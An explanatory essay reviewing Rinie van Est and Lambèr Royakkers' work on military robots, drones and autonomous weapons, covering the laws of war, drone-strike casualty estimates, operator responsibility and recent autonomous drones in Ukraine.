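# Rinie van Est on military robots, drones and autonomous weapons

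## Van Est's work on military robots, and why he separates unarmed from armed machines

Rinie van Est (born 1964) is a Dutch researcher who studies the effects of new technologies on society. He has written about military robots, drones and autonomous weapons since 2010. He studied applied physics in Eindhoven and political science in Amsterdam, wrote a doctoral thesis on the politics of wind energy, and joined the Rathenau Instituut in The Hague in 1997, according to Eindhoven University of Technology. He also holds that university's chair of Technology Assessment and Governance, according to his Rathenau Instituut staff page, *Prof. Dr. ir. Rinie van Est*. He wrote nearly all of his work on military robots with Lambèr Royakkers, an ethicist in Eindhoven, and one can rarely tell which of them an argument came from.

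Technology assessment is research into a technology's social, ethical and legal effects, done to inform parliament and public debate. The Rathenau Instituut says in *About us* that it does this for both houses of the Dutch parliament and for the European Parliament, either on request or on its own initiative. Its readers may soon have to vote on a purchase or a treaty.

In *A Literature Review on New Robotics*, Royakkers and van Est (2015) ask the same questions about every kind of robot: what it can do now and may do later, which ethical problems it raises, and what politicians should put on the agenda. Most of their pages on war report other people's positions, so a sentence from the middle of a chapter often does not express van Est's own view. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin expects robots to behave better than soldiers, while the computer scientist Noel Sharkey and the philosopher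 Robert Sparrow doubt it. Royakkers and van Est's own recommendations are short and come late, though they occasionally give a judgment earlier, as when they call the claim that robots will make leaders quicker to go to war "not entirely convincing".

### The texts and who signed them

In the first, a journal article titled *The cubicle warrior*, Royakkers and van Est (2010) used Peter Singer's term for a soldier who fights from a control room far from the battlefield, and asked whether such a soldier can still be held responsible for the people he kills.

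The main work, the Rathenau Instituut's *Overal robots* ("Robots everywhere") by Royakkers, Floortje Daemen and van Est, followed two years later, in 2012. It covers robots in the home, care, traffic, the police and the army. The institute condensed it for politicians in *Robotrevolutie vraagt om actie* (2012), which calls for a ban on autonomous armed robots. The 2015 review draws on the same research, but its military section calls for a broad international debate and does not include the ban. In 2012 the authors expected armed ground robots on the battlefield in the short term, but in the 2015 review they no longer did.

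Royakkers and van Est, this time without Daemen, then published an English book, *Just Ordinary Robots* (Routledge, 2016). In its foreword, Frans Brom, the institute's head of technology assessment, called it an "updated and drastically revised version" of the Dutch one. That description fits the military chapter. The Dutch chapter's title was a question about whether the military robot was suitable or unsuitable, while the English one refers to "the ethics behind various degrees of autonomy". The English chapter adds a part on targeted killing and treats the responsibility of manufacturers, operators and commanding officers under separate headings, where the Dutch chapter had concentrated on makers and operators. The sections on Dutch policy are gone, but the ban remains. For the interview that closes the chapter, Royakkers and van Est had spoken in 2012 to Marcial Hernandez, a member of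 parliament for the right-wing PVV and a former army officer, who wanted as many robots as possible. In the English book they instead interviewed Jürgen Altmann, a physicist who had helped to found a committee that campaigns for limits on robot weapons.

The institute later published two papers for parliament without personal names. The first is a 2018 discussion note on regulating drones and "killer robots", written for a parliamentary round table that Prins (2019), in *Spreektekst bijeenkomst Drones en Killer Robots*, dates to 21 January 2019. The second is the Rathenau Instituut's *Maatregelen voor cybervrede* (2019), written for a committee debate that October. Its sources include a 2019 report on cyber conflict that Van Est co-wrote with Jurriën Hamer and Royakkers, but this is not enough to attribute the paper's position on autonomous weapons to him.

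### Three kinds of armed robot, three positions for the human

Royakkers, Daemen and van Est define a military robot as an unmanned, reusable system for military purposes with some degree of autonomy. "Reusable" excludes torpedoes, ballistic missiles, smart bombs and mines. "Some autonomy" excludes anything that works like a remote-controlled toy car. Their first kind of armed robot, which a person commands from a distance, still qualifies because it carries out some programmed activities in response to its sensors.

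They sort armed robots by who, or what, takes the decision to fire:

- **Remotely controlled robots** leave that decision to a human operator. In 2012 most armed robots were of this kind. Examples are the Predator, an aircraft that crews in Nevada flew over Afghanistan, and SWORDS, a ground vehicle with machine guns that the American army sent to Iraq in 2007.
- **Autonomous robots** select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. In the 2012 scheme they follow explicit programming and a fixed algorithm, so that people can predict what they will do and trace afterwards why they did it.
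- **Self-learning robots** build up their own model of a task from examples. Nobody can predict their actions or trace them afterwards. The authors thought these were still decades from the battlefield.

Autonomous weapons already existed then. Dutch frigates carried the Goalkeeper, a gun that detects an incoming missile, calculates its path, aims and fires by itself. South Korea had just placed a first SGR-A1 at a guard post on its northern border as a test. This stationary robot can detect intruders within 500 metres and shoot them without human intervention. The scheme puts both weapons in the same category, although they differ morally because the Goalkeeper shoots at missiles and the SGR-A1 at people.

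The line between autonomous and self-learning robots is also less firm than it looks. A fixed program is predictable in principle, but the authors themselves point out, in discussing safety, that whole teams write the software for these robots and no single programmer knows all of it. By 2019 the Rathenau Instituut was using a looser description: weapons that use artificial intelligence to take decisions about attacks "at various levels".

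A second set of terms describes the human's role in the decision to attack. A person "in the loop" makes the decision, while a machine with the person "out of the loop" makes it alone. "On the loop" falls between these, and the 2012 book uses it for two different arrangements. In the military chapter, following Sharkey, the operator has moved from controlling the robot to supervising it. In the closing chapter, the operator still acts, and the system increasingly advises on what to do.

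The two arrangements differ in practice because an attack goes ahead if a supervisor does nothing, while an adviser's suggestion has no effect until somebody acts on it. The authors could reply that the difference shrinks if operators accept nearly every suggestion, which they do worry about. But whether operators behave that way is an empirical question, and a definition that covers both arrangements makes it easy to assume the answer. A law that required a human "on the loop" would also mean little until somebody specified which arrangement it required.

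### The rules of war

The case against armed robots relies heavily on law, and a box in the 2012 chapter explains the basics. Lawyers distinguish between two bodies of rules.

*Ius ad bellum* governs whether a state may use force. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids force, with exceptions for self-defence and for responding to threats to international peace or breaches of it. Royakkers, Daemen and van Est add conditions familiar from the just-war tradition: war must be a last resort, serve a just cause with the right intention, have a reasonable chance of success, and use means in proportion to its aim. They also list authorisation by the UN Security Council as a general requirement. That is too strict, since a state under attack may defend itself without waiting for the Council.

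*Ius in bello* governs how the parties fight, whoever started the war. Most lawyers keep the name "international humanitarian law" for this second body of rules, although the book uses it for both. Later arguments about robots need two of its principles:

- **Distinction**, which the authors call discrimination, requires attackers to tell fighters from civilians, and military targets from civilian objects such as hospitals and churches. Fighters who have surrendered or lie wounded are no longer lawful targets.
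- **Proportionality** allows civilian deaths as a side effect of an attack only if they are in proportion to the military advantage.

The box also gives the norm of double effect, under which an attacker may foresee harm to civilians but may not intend it.

Both principles concern judgement rather than aim. A weapon that lands within a metre of its aiming point can still hit the wrong person because somebody misjudged who that person was. Proportionality requires weighing lives against military gain, and there is no agreed way to measure one against the other. So although everybody in the debate agrees that drones have accurate sensors, those sensors do less than it seems to ensure that an attack meets either principle.

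### Unarmed robots and the principle of unnecessary risk

Van Est and his co-authors find few objections to unarmed robots, since these machines attack nobody, though they mention a possible loss of privacy for civilians. Unarmed robots do dull, dirty and dangerous jobs, such as guarding a camp around the clock, scouting a route, or forcing the door of a hostile building to see who is inside. Their main job is dealing with roadside bombs, which had caused forty per cent of American military deaths in the Iraq war by 2008. At the end of that year the United States had 12,000 ground robots in Iraq, mostly for this work. Researchers were also developing vehicles that could reach a wounded soldier and apply an oxygen mask or a defibrillator, because ninety per cent of deaths occur in the first half hour after an incident and medics often cannot get there in time.

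Besides the absence of objections, there is a positive argument for using robots here. The philosopher Bradley Strawser holds that it is wrong to order a soldier to risk death in a task that a robot could have done. Under this principle, which he calls the principle of unnecessary risk, using the robot is a duty and not merely permissible. In their closing chapter, Royakkers, Daemen and van Est apply the principle to finding and dismantling roadside bombs. It is hard to dispute in this case, because if the robot clears the bomb as well as the soldier would, the soldier avoids the risk and nobody is worse off.

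Strawser, however, meant the principle for armed robots too, and it contains no exception for them. A soldier who searches a house has a fraction of a second to decide whether the figure in the doorway is a fighter. A remotely operated robot could go in first, and its operator could hold fire until somebody shot at it. On Strawser's reasoning, commanders ought to send the robot. The authors therefore need other grounds for separating unarmed from armed machines, and they have three: the rules on targets, the difficulty of holding someone responsible, and the spread of cheap armed robots to terrorists. All three concern people other than the soldier the robot protects. The principle is strongest when no such people are involved, which is nearly the case in bomb disposal.

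The separation between unarmed and armed machines works well for bomb-disposal robots but less well for aircraft. The 2012 chapter mentions in passing that small unarmed aircraft can look for targets and pass on their positions for a conventional air strike. Such a drone carries no weapon but helps to kill, and misidentifying people on the ground is as serious at that stage as it is in the cockpit. The chapter does not discuss this further. At the 2019 round table, Corien Prins, who chaired the Dutch government's scientific council, raised a related difficulty when she asked how anyone could tell from a distance whether a drone was a model aircraft, a flying camera or a weapon.

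### "Robots, unless" and the Dutch purchases

The Netherlands wanted to buy aircraft. In November 2011 Hernandez proposed that the government follow the principle "robots, unless" in every purchase of military equipment, which meant buying the unmanned option unless there was a reason against it. Hans Hillen, the defence minister, replied that policy already supported the principle but that there was no money for more robots.

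Royakkers, Daemen and van Est back the principle for unarmed robots only. They complain that nobody in government had said what "unless" meant. Without a list of reasons that would count against a robot, they write, the principle is largely empty, both socially and ethically. They add that the debate had started far too late, and that the country could hardly influence military robots any more, except by choosing for or against autonomous ones. By contrast, Hernandez, in the interview printed after their chapter, wanted to buy the systems first and then discuss the ethics of their use. He too thought a human should keep final responsibility, but could imagine an exception for places where nobody has any reason to be, such as the waters around an oil rig off Nigeria.

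The dispute was relevant to a purchase then under way. The ministry planned to spend between 100 and 250 million euros on four unarmed surveillance drones and their ground equipment. Hillen did not rule out armed drones later, arguing that you have to know how a system attacks to defend against it. From the ministry's papers, the authors inferred that it would probably choose the Reaper, the Predator's larger successor, which was designed for combat. Cheaper reconnaissance drones met the stated requirements, but the ministry said it wanted an aircraft that could easily carry weapons if the need arose later.

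The authors also questioned the F-35, the expensive manned fighter that was to replace the F-16. They argued that drones could do its reconnaissance work for less and that the F-35 would probably be out of date by the time it arrived after 2020. They cited Bert Kreemers, who wrote in a 2009 dissertation that the F-16 could fly until 2022, not just until 2014 as the ministry maintained. They argued that the billions for the F-35 would be better spent on unmanned systems.

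This is the weakest part of the chapter. Reconnaissance is only one of a fighter's tasks, and a drone that took over the others would have to carry weapons. Van Est and his co-authors did not want the government to buy armed drones before it had thought the matter through. Elsewhere in the book, they also warn that American experience does not support the assumption that military robots save money and labour.

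The government chose the F-35 in 2013 and has since ordered more than fifty. The F-16s stayed in Dutch service until 2024, so Kreemers was closer than the ministry on that point. The Netherlands ordered four unarmed Reapers in 2018 and later decided to double the number. In 2023 the ministry announced that it would arm them. It could do so without buying a different aircraft because the surveillance drone it had chosen years earlier could carry weapons.

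## Remotely controlled drones: more strikes and a detached operator

In the Rathenau Instituut's 2012 book, Royakkers, Daemen and van Est grant that remotely controlled drones can protect civilians as well as crews. They cite the Kosovo war, in which NATO pilots stayed above 15,000 feet, where enemy fire could not reach them, and from that height mistook a convoy of refugees for Serbian tanks and hit it. An unmanned aircraft can fly lower because no crew dies if it crashes, and its cameras give the operator a better chance of seeing who is below.

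The operator also has more time to decide than a soldier who must shoot first to survive. In their 2010 article on the cubicle warrior, Royakkers and van Est add that distance may remove some of the causes of war crimes, since an operator in Nevada has less cause for fear or revenge. In an American army survey in Iraq, fewer than half of the soldiers and marines thought that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. Those who were angry, stressed or in mourning were more likely to say that they had mistreated civilians.

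The crew's safety depends on the kind of drone, though. In Ukraine, operators of small attack drones have often worked within a few kilometres of the front, where the enemy hunts them. Van Est and his co-authors wrote about operators like those in Nevada, who work far from the battlefield.

### Whether drones make war easier to start

The philosopher Peter Asaro, the legal scholar Paul Kahn and Noel Sharkey object that leaders will go to war more readily if few of their own soldiers are at risk of dying and if robots eventually cost less than soldiers. Dead soldiers and high costs are two of the main political reasons for not starting a war. Van Est and his co-authors give three reasons for doubting the argument.

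They write that robots do not change the legal conditions for using force. That is true, but it does not answer the objection, which is about how leaders behave under those conditions.

They also argue that robots could strengthen the Security Council by making governments more willing to join United Nations missions. Governments may stay out of these missions, and they are unwilling to accept many casualties when they have no vital interest at stake. But if so, robots do lower the threshold for using force, and the argument is only that this threshold is sometimes too high.

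They also cite Ronald Arkin's suggestion that states without robots will be quicker to negotiate with states that have them. This deterrence works only while few states have robots, and the same book describes their spread to other countries as almost unavoidable.

So the objection is stronger than the authors allow. It also resembles an argument they accept two pages later, that armies use a weapon more often when each use does less damage. The American campaign in Pakistan fits both arguments. The United States was not at war with Pakistan, no Security Council resolution authorised the strikes, and it is hard to imagine Washington sending manned bombers over the country for years.

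### Precision and the number of strikes

Sharkey argues that drones can increase the total harm even though each attack does less. A commander who has only a B-52 bomber will leave many targets alone, because bombing them would kill too many civilians. With a drone, the same commander will find some of those targets acceptable, including ones close to people's homes, so there are more attacks.

As evidence, the authors cite estimates by the New America Foundation, an American think tank that counts the strikes from news reports. The last three rows of the table are based on its numbers.

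| | 2004–2007 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| US drone strikes in Pakistan | 9 | 118 |
| People killed | about 100 | 800 |
| Civilians among them | 9 | 46 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Civilian share of all deaths | 9% | 6% |
| Civilians killed per year | about 2 | 46 |

Civilian deaths per strike fell by about 60 per cent, but total civilian deaths rose fivefold. Since the first column covers four years, civilian deaths per year rose about twentyfold.

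These numbers fit Sharkey's argument, but they do not show that precision caused the increase. The United States used drones in both periods, so a difference in precision between drones and bombers cannot explain why the yearly number of strikes was about 50 times as high in 2010. Sharkey compares the use of drones with a world without them, in which the Americans might have left these targets alone, bombed them from manned aircraft, or pressed the Pakistani army to attack. The number of drone strikes cannot show which of these they would have done.

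The evidence is better for one step of the argument, the widening range of targets. Miller (2011), in *Increased Drone Strikes in Pakistan*, reported that drones killed at least 581 militants in 2010, two of whom were prominent enough to appear on an American list of most-wanted terrorists. Bergen (2013), who had worked on New America's count, told a Senate committee that strikes had also become more frequent, from an average of one every 40 days to one every 4 days by mid-2011.

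In a note, the authors warn that casualty estimates vary widely, and that Pakistan Body Count claimed fifty civilians were killed for every militant. That is close to the ratio in a 2009 report in the Pakistani newspaper The News, which listed 687 civilians and 14 al-Qaeda men killed. The Jamestown Foundation's *New Light on the Accuracy of the CIA’s Predator Drone Campaign* (2010) calculates from these figures that 98 per cent of the dead were civilians. The tally apparently had only those two categories, so local Taliban fighters may have been counted as civilians. Royakkers and van Est had used the figure of 687 in their 2010 article, but two years later the book relied on one of the lowest estimates.

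New America's count changed as well. Its study of early 2010 put the dead since 2004 at 830 to 1,210, of whom 550 to 850 were militants, according to Ceasefire.ca's *The Year of the Drone*. That leaves 280 to 360 others, or roughly a third. Yet for the whole campaign up to the end of 2013, the foundation counted only 258 to 307 civilians among 2,080 to 3,428 dead, as Nasir (2014) reported. The later figures leave 200 to 330 people counted as neither militants nor civilians, which probably explains part of the difference.

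The table's early column is more doubtful. The New Republic's *Civilian Casualties of Drone Strikes* cites a document from the administration of Pakistan's tribal areas that lists at least 147 civilians killed from 2006 to 2009, 94 of them children. If many of them died before 2008, deaths per strike fell more steeply than the table suggests, and total deaths rose less or not at all.

For 2010, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Pakistan* lists 128 strikes and 89 to 197 civilian deaths, or between 0.7 and 1.5 deaths per strike. Its civilian death count is two to four times New America's. Zenko (2014) averaged three trackers over the first ten years and found 376 civilian deaths in 371 strikes, or about one per strike. Columbia Law School attributes the uncertainty largely to American secrecy, which leaves the trackers dependent on press reports.

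The toll had stopped rising by 2014, when the United States carried out 25 strikes in Pakistan and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism recorded at most two civilian deaths. A precise weapon makes many strikes possible, but how often a government strikes is a political decision.

It is also unclear how precise the drones were in practice. Common Dreams (2016) calculates that official American figures imply about one civilian death for every seven covert strikes, compared with one for every eleven international airstrikes in Afghanistan in 2014. The settings differ, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of using drones, but it counts against the idea that good cameras are enough to protect civilians.

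A body count also leaves out how strikes affect the rest of the population. Baitullah Mehsud, who commanded the Pakistani Taliban until an American drone killed him in August 2009, claimed that every civilian killed in an airstrike brought him three or four suicide bombers, mostly from the victims' families. He had good reason to exaggerate, but the authors are right that an army trying to stabilise a region needs the support of the people who live there, many of whom regard attacks by unmanned aircraft as cowardly.

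### The case against holding the operator responsible

Sparrow had argued that the problem of responsibility disappears if a human operator approves every use of lethal force. Royakkers and van Est wrote their 2010 article to dispute this. They do not accept Sparrow's view that a war is just only if somebody can answer for each civilian death. They do think it matters that somebody can, because victims and the public find it unsatisfactory otherwise, and because armies may not learn from their mistakes. Their argument runs as follows:

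1. We can reasonably hold people responsible for a decision only if they made it freely and knowingly. The second condition covers what they should have known as well as what they did know.
2. Operators fight through a screen, at no physical risk, with equipment that resembles a computer game. This conditions them to see the enemy as less than human.
3. Dehumanising the victim is one of the mechanisms of what the psychologist Albert Bandura calls moral disengagement, a state in which people do harm without the guilt that would normally stop them.
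4. Morally disengaged operators are not fully aware that the blips on the screen are human beings. They therefore lack the knowledge that responsibility requires.

Bandura's work and later studies support the third step. The second step, the one about drones, relies mainly on two quotations from Peter Singer's book *Wired for War*. In one, a young drone pilot says "It's like a video game" and calls it cool. In the other, a man says that "killing people is like squashing an ant" and that afterwards you go for pizza.

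That remark came from Steven Green, an American infantryman, not a drone operator. He was speaking to the reporter Andrew Tilghman in Iraq in 2006, and a court later convicted him of raping an Iraqi girl and murdering her and her family. Royakkers and van Est use the remark as their most chilling evidence of indifference but wrongly attribute it to a cubicle warrior, and the 2012 book repeats the mistake.

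The fourth step has a different problem. An operator who does not feel the weight of killing can still know that a missile kills people. Even an operator who has half forgotten this ought to know it, and by the authors' own definition that is enough for responsibility. If a lack of guilt removed responsibility, the most callous soldiers would have the best excuse. The argument works better for an operator whom somebody else has kept ignorant, which is the situation the rest of the article describes.

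### Edited images, moral advice and speed

Royakkers and van Est expect three developments to make operators more detached. They call the first "photo shopping the war". Watching people die on a screen is stressful, so the army might replace the video with abstract symbols. Royakkers and van Est also describe a horror scenario, though they cite nobody who proposed it, in which operators believe they are playing a game while they kill real people. They write that this would technically be a small step once the video is replaced. Such operators would clearly not be responsible for the deaths, because somebody had deceived them.

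The second development is building moral rules into the machine. Arkin, who also thinks that robots could one day outdo soldiers, was using US Army funding to develop an "ethical governor", a program that checks a planned attack against rules derived from the laws of war. In the version the 2012 book describes, the robot shows which munitions could destroy the target and how much damage each would do. If the operator picks one that would cause too much harm to civilians, the program gives a warning and blocks the weapon. The operator can override the block, but knows that doing so may lead to prosecution.

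Van Est and his co-authors list this system among both the benefits and the dangers of remote control. The danger is that operators stop making moral choices and simply do what the machine advises. Royakkers and van Est borrow the term "moral buffer" from the engineer and former fighter pilot Mary Cummings to describe how operators can tell themselves that the robot made the decision.

Both assessments can be right, because they apply to different moments. An operator who overrides a warning knows more than one who never received it, and is easier to hold responsible. But when the program gives no warning, an operator who has used it for a few months may take that as permission to strike, even though the program may only have failed to recognise a wedding party.

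The third development is speed. Robots can combine information from many sources much faster than people, and the American army wanted faster decisions. The operator then gets a picture that is too "clean" and has to act on it at once. It doesn't show what the system left out or how reliable the rest is. Royakkers and van Est cite an experiment in which people who had to judge immediately were less accurate when they received their information indirectly. They also mention the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as a warning that automated systems can push commanders into deciding too early.

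This seems to contradict the claim that operators have extra time. Both claims can be true if operators gain time because they are at a safe distance, but an army that values speed hurries them.

In each of the three cases the operator moves from controlling the robot to monitoring it. The authors add that people who believe they have little control over an outcome are more likely to go along with something unethical. They conclude that operators have become "marionettes of digitalized warfare" whom we cannot reasonably hold responsible. This is plausible for operators who must act on a picture they cannot check, but much less so for the Predator crews of 2010, who watched live video and fired the missiles themselves. Where the conclusion does hold, it is a problem for the authors' later proposal to ban autonomous weapons, since they want a human in the loop so that somebody is responsible.

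### What operators wrote in their diaries

*Drone Personnel* (2017) quotes the article's phrase about morally disengaged operators as an example of a common fear about drone warfare. Yet even the 2012 book contains evidence against the idea that operators are detached. It reports that many Predator operators suffered from physical and emotional exhaustion and from tension at home. An operator might witness a massacre and be unable to intervene, then drive home and help the children with their homework.

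The authors connect the two findings through the interface. In their account, stress led to more abstract images, and those images led to indifference. This can be true only if somebody actually changed the images, and the Rathenau Instituut's book is inconsistent about whether anyone did. Its section on operators presents the change as a fact, but ten pages later the book describes it as under consideration. The 2010 article mentions only proposals. The book cites two press reports, from 2005 and 2006, for the change, but the article uses them only as evidence of fatigue. The change had probably not happened.

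About a decade later, Rauch and Ansari published much richer evidence in *Waging War from Remote Cubicles*. They obtained the private diaries of 43 people in the US Air Force's drone programme, who had kept them for their own reasons. The Air Force had not encouraged the diaries and had no access to them. Rauch and Ansari then interviewed each diarist for 45 minutes to two hours, and one of the researchers visited a base several times.

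The diarists followed the same families on live video for long periods and did not come to see them as blips. One wrote of having "attended" a son's wedding and, after American strikes, the burials of several relatives. On quiet nights a crew would check on a local woman they had nicknamed Kim Kardashian, to keep up with her love life. Rauch and Ansari call this "distanciated intimacy": the operator is thousands of miles away but knows the people on the screen better than a bomber pilot could. After a strike, the crew waits about half a minute for the smoke to clear and then sees who is dead.

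The operators had mixed feelings about this. Many were proud of protecting troops on the ground, and some were glad to be home for school recitals. They also felt guilt and shame, for instance about a practice of treating any male over twelve as a possible combatant. Lawyers advised them up to the last moment before a strike, which was new to former fighter pilots, but some still doubted that their actions were legal. Rauch and Ansari saw no operators who denied responsibility or blamed the technology, though Royakkers and van Est would have expected many.

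They sorted the diarists by how they coped. Twenty fell back on military values and the chain of command, 17 found a new purpose in the work, such as protecting fellow soldiers, and seven treated it as a well-paid job and tried not to think about it. (These total 44, one more than the number of diarists.) The last seven come closest to the disengaged operator of the 2010 article. Fourteen people eventually left, including six of these seven. One had been spending half his salary on alcohol, Xanax and sleep aids.

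Some operators in the diaries are morally disengaged in Bandura's sense, despite what Rauch and Ansari say about denials. One decided that it was not his job to question authority because his superiors had more information, which shifts responsibility to them. Another was "OK" with accidental deaths near an insurgent and asked who would spend time with a murderer, which blames the victims. But both men seem to have become disengaged after seeing too much of the people they killed, which is nearly the opposite of what Royakkers and van Est describe.

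An attack in the Afghan province of Uruzgan in February 2010 shows how quickly an operator's attitude can change. A drone crew had followed three vehicles for hours before American missiles killed 23 civilians. Before the strike, the crew's sensor operator had said "more dudes, more chances". An hour and a half later, after the missiles had hit, the video showed women and children, and the operator no longer felt comfortable about shooting.

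Rauch and Ansari found their diarists through referrals from colleagues, and people who keep a diary probably reflect more than most, so we cannot infer from this sample how common any of these reactions are. Some operators are surely indifferent, but the study shows that working behind a screen does not make everyone so.

Utrecht University's *That really appeals to me* summarises a study by van der Maarel, Verweij, Kramer and Molendijk, who found that soldiers had joined up for "real" operations and now wondered whether they had become soldiers to fight from behind a computer.

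### An interface that does not hide the consequences

Van Est and his co-authors want designers to build an interface that reduces the operator's stress without creating moral distance, so that operators decide in full awareness of what they are doing and can answer for it morally and legally. Royakkers and van Est, following Sparrow, call this a real challenge and ask for more psychological research.

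Judging by the diaries, it is even harder than they thought. Much of the distress came from seeing the consequences clearly, and a screen cannot show operators a dead child without exposing them to that distress. But other causes had little to do with the screen. Operators went from a strike to a family dinner within half an hour. They often did not know why a particular person was on the target list. When they asked their superiors for help, the superiors told them that a soldier never shows weakness. The Air Force could address all of these causes without changing the video, by giving operators time off between shifts, better information about targets and proper counselling.

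## Autonomous weapons: the laws of war and who answers for mistakes

Royakkers, Daemen and van Est expected armies to hand the decision to kill to machines gradually. The Rathenau Instituut's 2012 book describes the drone operator's move from controlling to monitoring as the start of this process. As the flow of information grows, operators defer to the machine more and more, until they only supervise decisions that the machine in effect makes. The book quotes Sharkey's summary of this process, "from in-the-loop to on-the-loop to out-the-loop". If this is right, an army could have autonomous weapons in practice while its rules still required a human to press the button.

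In 2014, a former American drone operator told The Intercept that the National Security Agency would locate a suspect's mobile phone, and that a strike could follow without anyone on the ground confirming who was carrying it. A human still fired the missile, but had little basis for questioning the choice of target.

The book gives cost as the main motive for making robots more autonomous, because remotely controlled ones are more expensive to build and need human operators. The American army's Future Combat Systems programme was meant to use robots as "force multipliers", so that one soldier could launch a large attack. The book describes the programme as current, though the Pentagon had cancelled it in 2009. In 2003 the Americans also tested a swarm of 120 small reconnaissance aircraft that stayed in contact with each other. Nobody can steer 120 aircraft at once, so a swarm has to fly itself,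 although a person could still choose what it attacks.

The war in Ukraine has added a motive for autonomy that the authors do not mention. Jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its operator, but a drone that can finish the attack alone does not need one. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will completely displace human targeting.

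### The forecasts and the weapons now in use

The 2012 book reprints a curve from a 2005 American defence document, showing human intervention falling steadily, autonomy overtaking remote control in 2010, and robots functioning by themselves by 2020. Van Est and his co-authors rejected this forecast because it was clear to them that military robots would not be able to operate autonomously in the coming years. They found realistic a later US Air Force estimate that put the first autonomous armed aircraft in 2047. Elsewhere, the book gives the date as "around 2050".

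Such weapons came much sooner. In *Initiatiefnota van het lid Belhaj over Autonome Wapensystemen* (2021), a policy paper, Salima Belhaj, then a Dutch member of parliament, described the Kargu, a small Turkish drone that can navigate, select a target and blow itself up on it. She wrote that the Turkish forces had ordered 500. UN experts reported that the Kargu was in Libya, but they wrote that unmanned combat aircraft "or" autonomous weapons such as the Kargu had "remotely engaged" retreating troops, which leaves open whether any Kargu chose its own target there.

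The evidence from Ukraine is stronger. On 6 July 2026 a small winged Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and crashed into a wall, and its wreckage killed three civilians. After examining the remains of this drone and several others, Ukrainian investigators believe they can prove that Russia lets artificial intelligence choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which relies on The New York Times. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the drone carried a minicomputer from the American company Nvidia, which does not sell it in Russia but whose products reach the country through resellers. Ukraine is a party to the war and has reasons to publicise such a finding.

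Ukrainian forces use similar software. Martyshchenko, in *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it, with no operator"), quotes someone delighted that the program detects a target from a kilometre away, when the operator may not see it at all. An operator who cannot see the target is formally in the loop but cannot check what the software has found. TNO, a Dutch research organisation that works for the defence ministry, writes in *Autonomous abilities* that armies are increasingly deploying autonomous weapons.

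So the authors were off by about 25 years. They were thinking of successors to the Predator, but the first autonomous attack aircraft were small, cheap and single-use. The book's definition of military robots excludes these aircraft because they cannot be reused. The authors also doubted that a robot could acquire empathy and common sense within ten years. They may have been right about that, but armies began using autonomous weapons anyway.

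### What the law requires a machine to judge

A weapon that chooses its own targets has to tell fighters from civilians. The 2012 book relies on scholars, including Sharkey, Sparrow and Asaro, who thought that no robot could do this. A camera or a heat sensor might detect a human being, but it could not establish anything more. To recognise a fighter, the machine would have to understand what people intend and predict what they are likely to do next. Programmers also lack a definition of a combatant that is clear enough to write as a rule, and insurgents often cannot be recognised as fighters. The machine would also have to notice when a fighter is badly wounded or wants to surrender.

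Proportionality raises a similar difficulty. No algorithm existed for the weighing it requires, and the same scholars thought that this too needed human judgement.

The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia illustrates both problems. A petrol station is normally a civilian object, and an attacker may target it only if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it brings a definite advantage. Software can learn what a petrol station looks like, but the station's appearance doesn't show whether army lorries fill up there, how many people will be queuing when the drone arrives, or how many of their deaths destroying the fuel would justify.

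Two things weaken the argument. The first is that it depends on the state of technology, as the authors acknowledge. The scholars they cite made an exception for very remarkable breakthroughs in artificial intelligence, and there have been some. Programs can now describe a scene and make a reasonable guess at what the people in it are doing, which is much more than detecting that something is human. Armies would have to test whether programs can do this on a small drone, in smoke, against an enemy who is trying to fool them.

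The laws of war bind people, so a machine does not have to weigh lives against military advantage if a commander has already done so. The officer who switches on the Goalkeeper, the Dutch navy's anti-missile gun, can judge in advance that anything approaching the ship at the speed of a missile is a lawful target, and that judgement will still hold a minute later. A commander who sends a drone to search a town for an hour has a much harder judgement to make, because he or she does not know what it will find. The argument that machines cannot do this weighing is therefore strongest against weapons that search widely and for a long time, but the book does not separate these from other weapons.

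### Closed areas and attacks on weapons only

Van Est and his co-authors discuss two proposals for avoiding these judgements. One is to confine the robots to "kill boxes", areas that civilians have received clear warning not to enter. Their example is the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea, a strip 250 kilometres long and 4 kilometres wide, where the SGR-A1 can shoot intruders. South Korea was considering more of these guns to replace some of the thousands of soldiers who patrol the zone.

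The authors make the practical objection that robots which may not come near civilians are of very limited use. The Korean example suggests a more serious objection. A person who crosses the zone may be a defector. Civilians who ignore a warning sign are still civilians, and a soldier who walks south with his hands up has surrendered. Closing the area makes mistakes rarer but does not remove the need to tell people apart. The South Koreans seem to have recognized this. According to Belhaj, the gun has an autonomous mode, but they use one in which a human must approve each attack.

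The other proposal comes from John Canning, an American naval engineer, who would let robots attack enemy weapons but not the people who carry them. The authors reply that many Afghan tribesmen carry a weapon without being insurgents, so a robot that selects targets by their weapons would still have trouble telling insurgents from civilians. An attack on a weapon can also kill too many bystanders to be proportionate.

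Both objections are sound for rifles in a village, but they hardly apply to a missile over the open sea, which has no crew and usually no bystanders nearby. The Goalkeeper satisfies both proposals, and the book never explains what would be wrong with it.

### Arkin's case for robot soldiers

Ronald Arkin accepts that autonomous robots will make mistakes but denies that this is a reason to keep them off the battlefield, because soldiers make mistakes too. He thinks better target recognition could, in the distant future, let robots reliably tell civilians from combatants, and that they would then do better than people. A robot feels no fear or desire for revenge. It does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire longer than a soldier would, and an army can sacrifice it to save a civilian. It could also record violations by the soldiers around it.

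The American army's survey in Iraq gives the comparison some support. A third of the soldiers thought torture should be allowed if it saved a comrade's life, and fewer than half would have reported a colleague for unethical behaviour. The survey shows how badly people under stress can behave, but Arkin also needs evidence that a robot would behave better, and he had none from a battlefield. The authors cite Asaro and the philosopher John Sullins against him. The rules of war are open to interpretation, so a robot that cannot understand a complicated social situation cannot apply them well, however calm it is.

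Van Est and his co-authors also argue that, even if Arkin were right about the mistakes, relatives of a dead civilian would have a right to know what happened, why, and who is responsible. A robot, unlike a human, cannot answer for the death. They cite Sparrow, who holds that the laws of war presuppose people who can be held responsible for the acts those laws govern.

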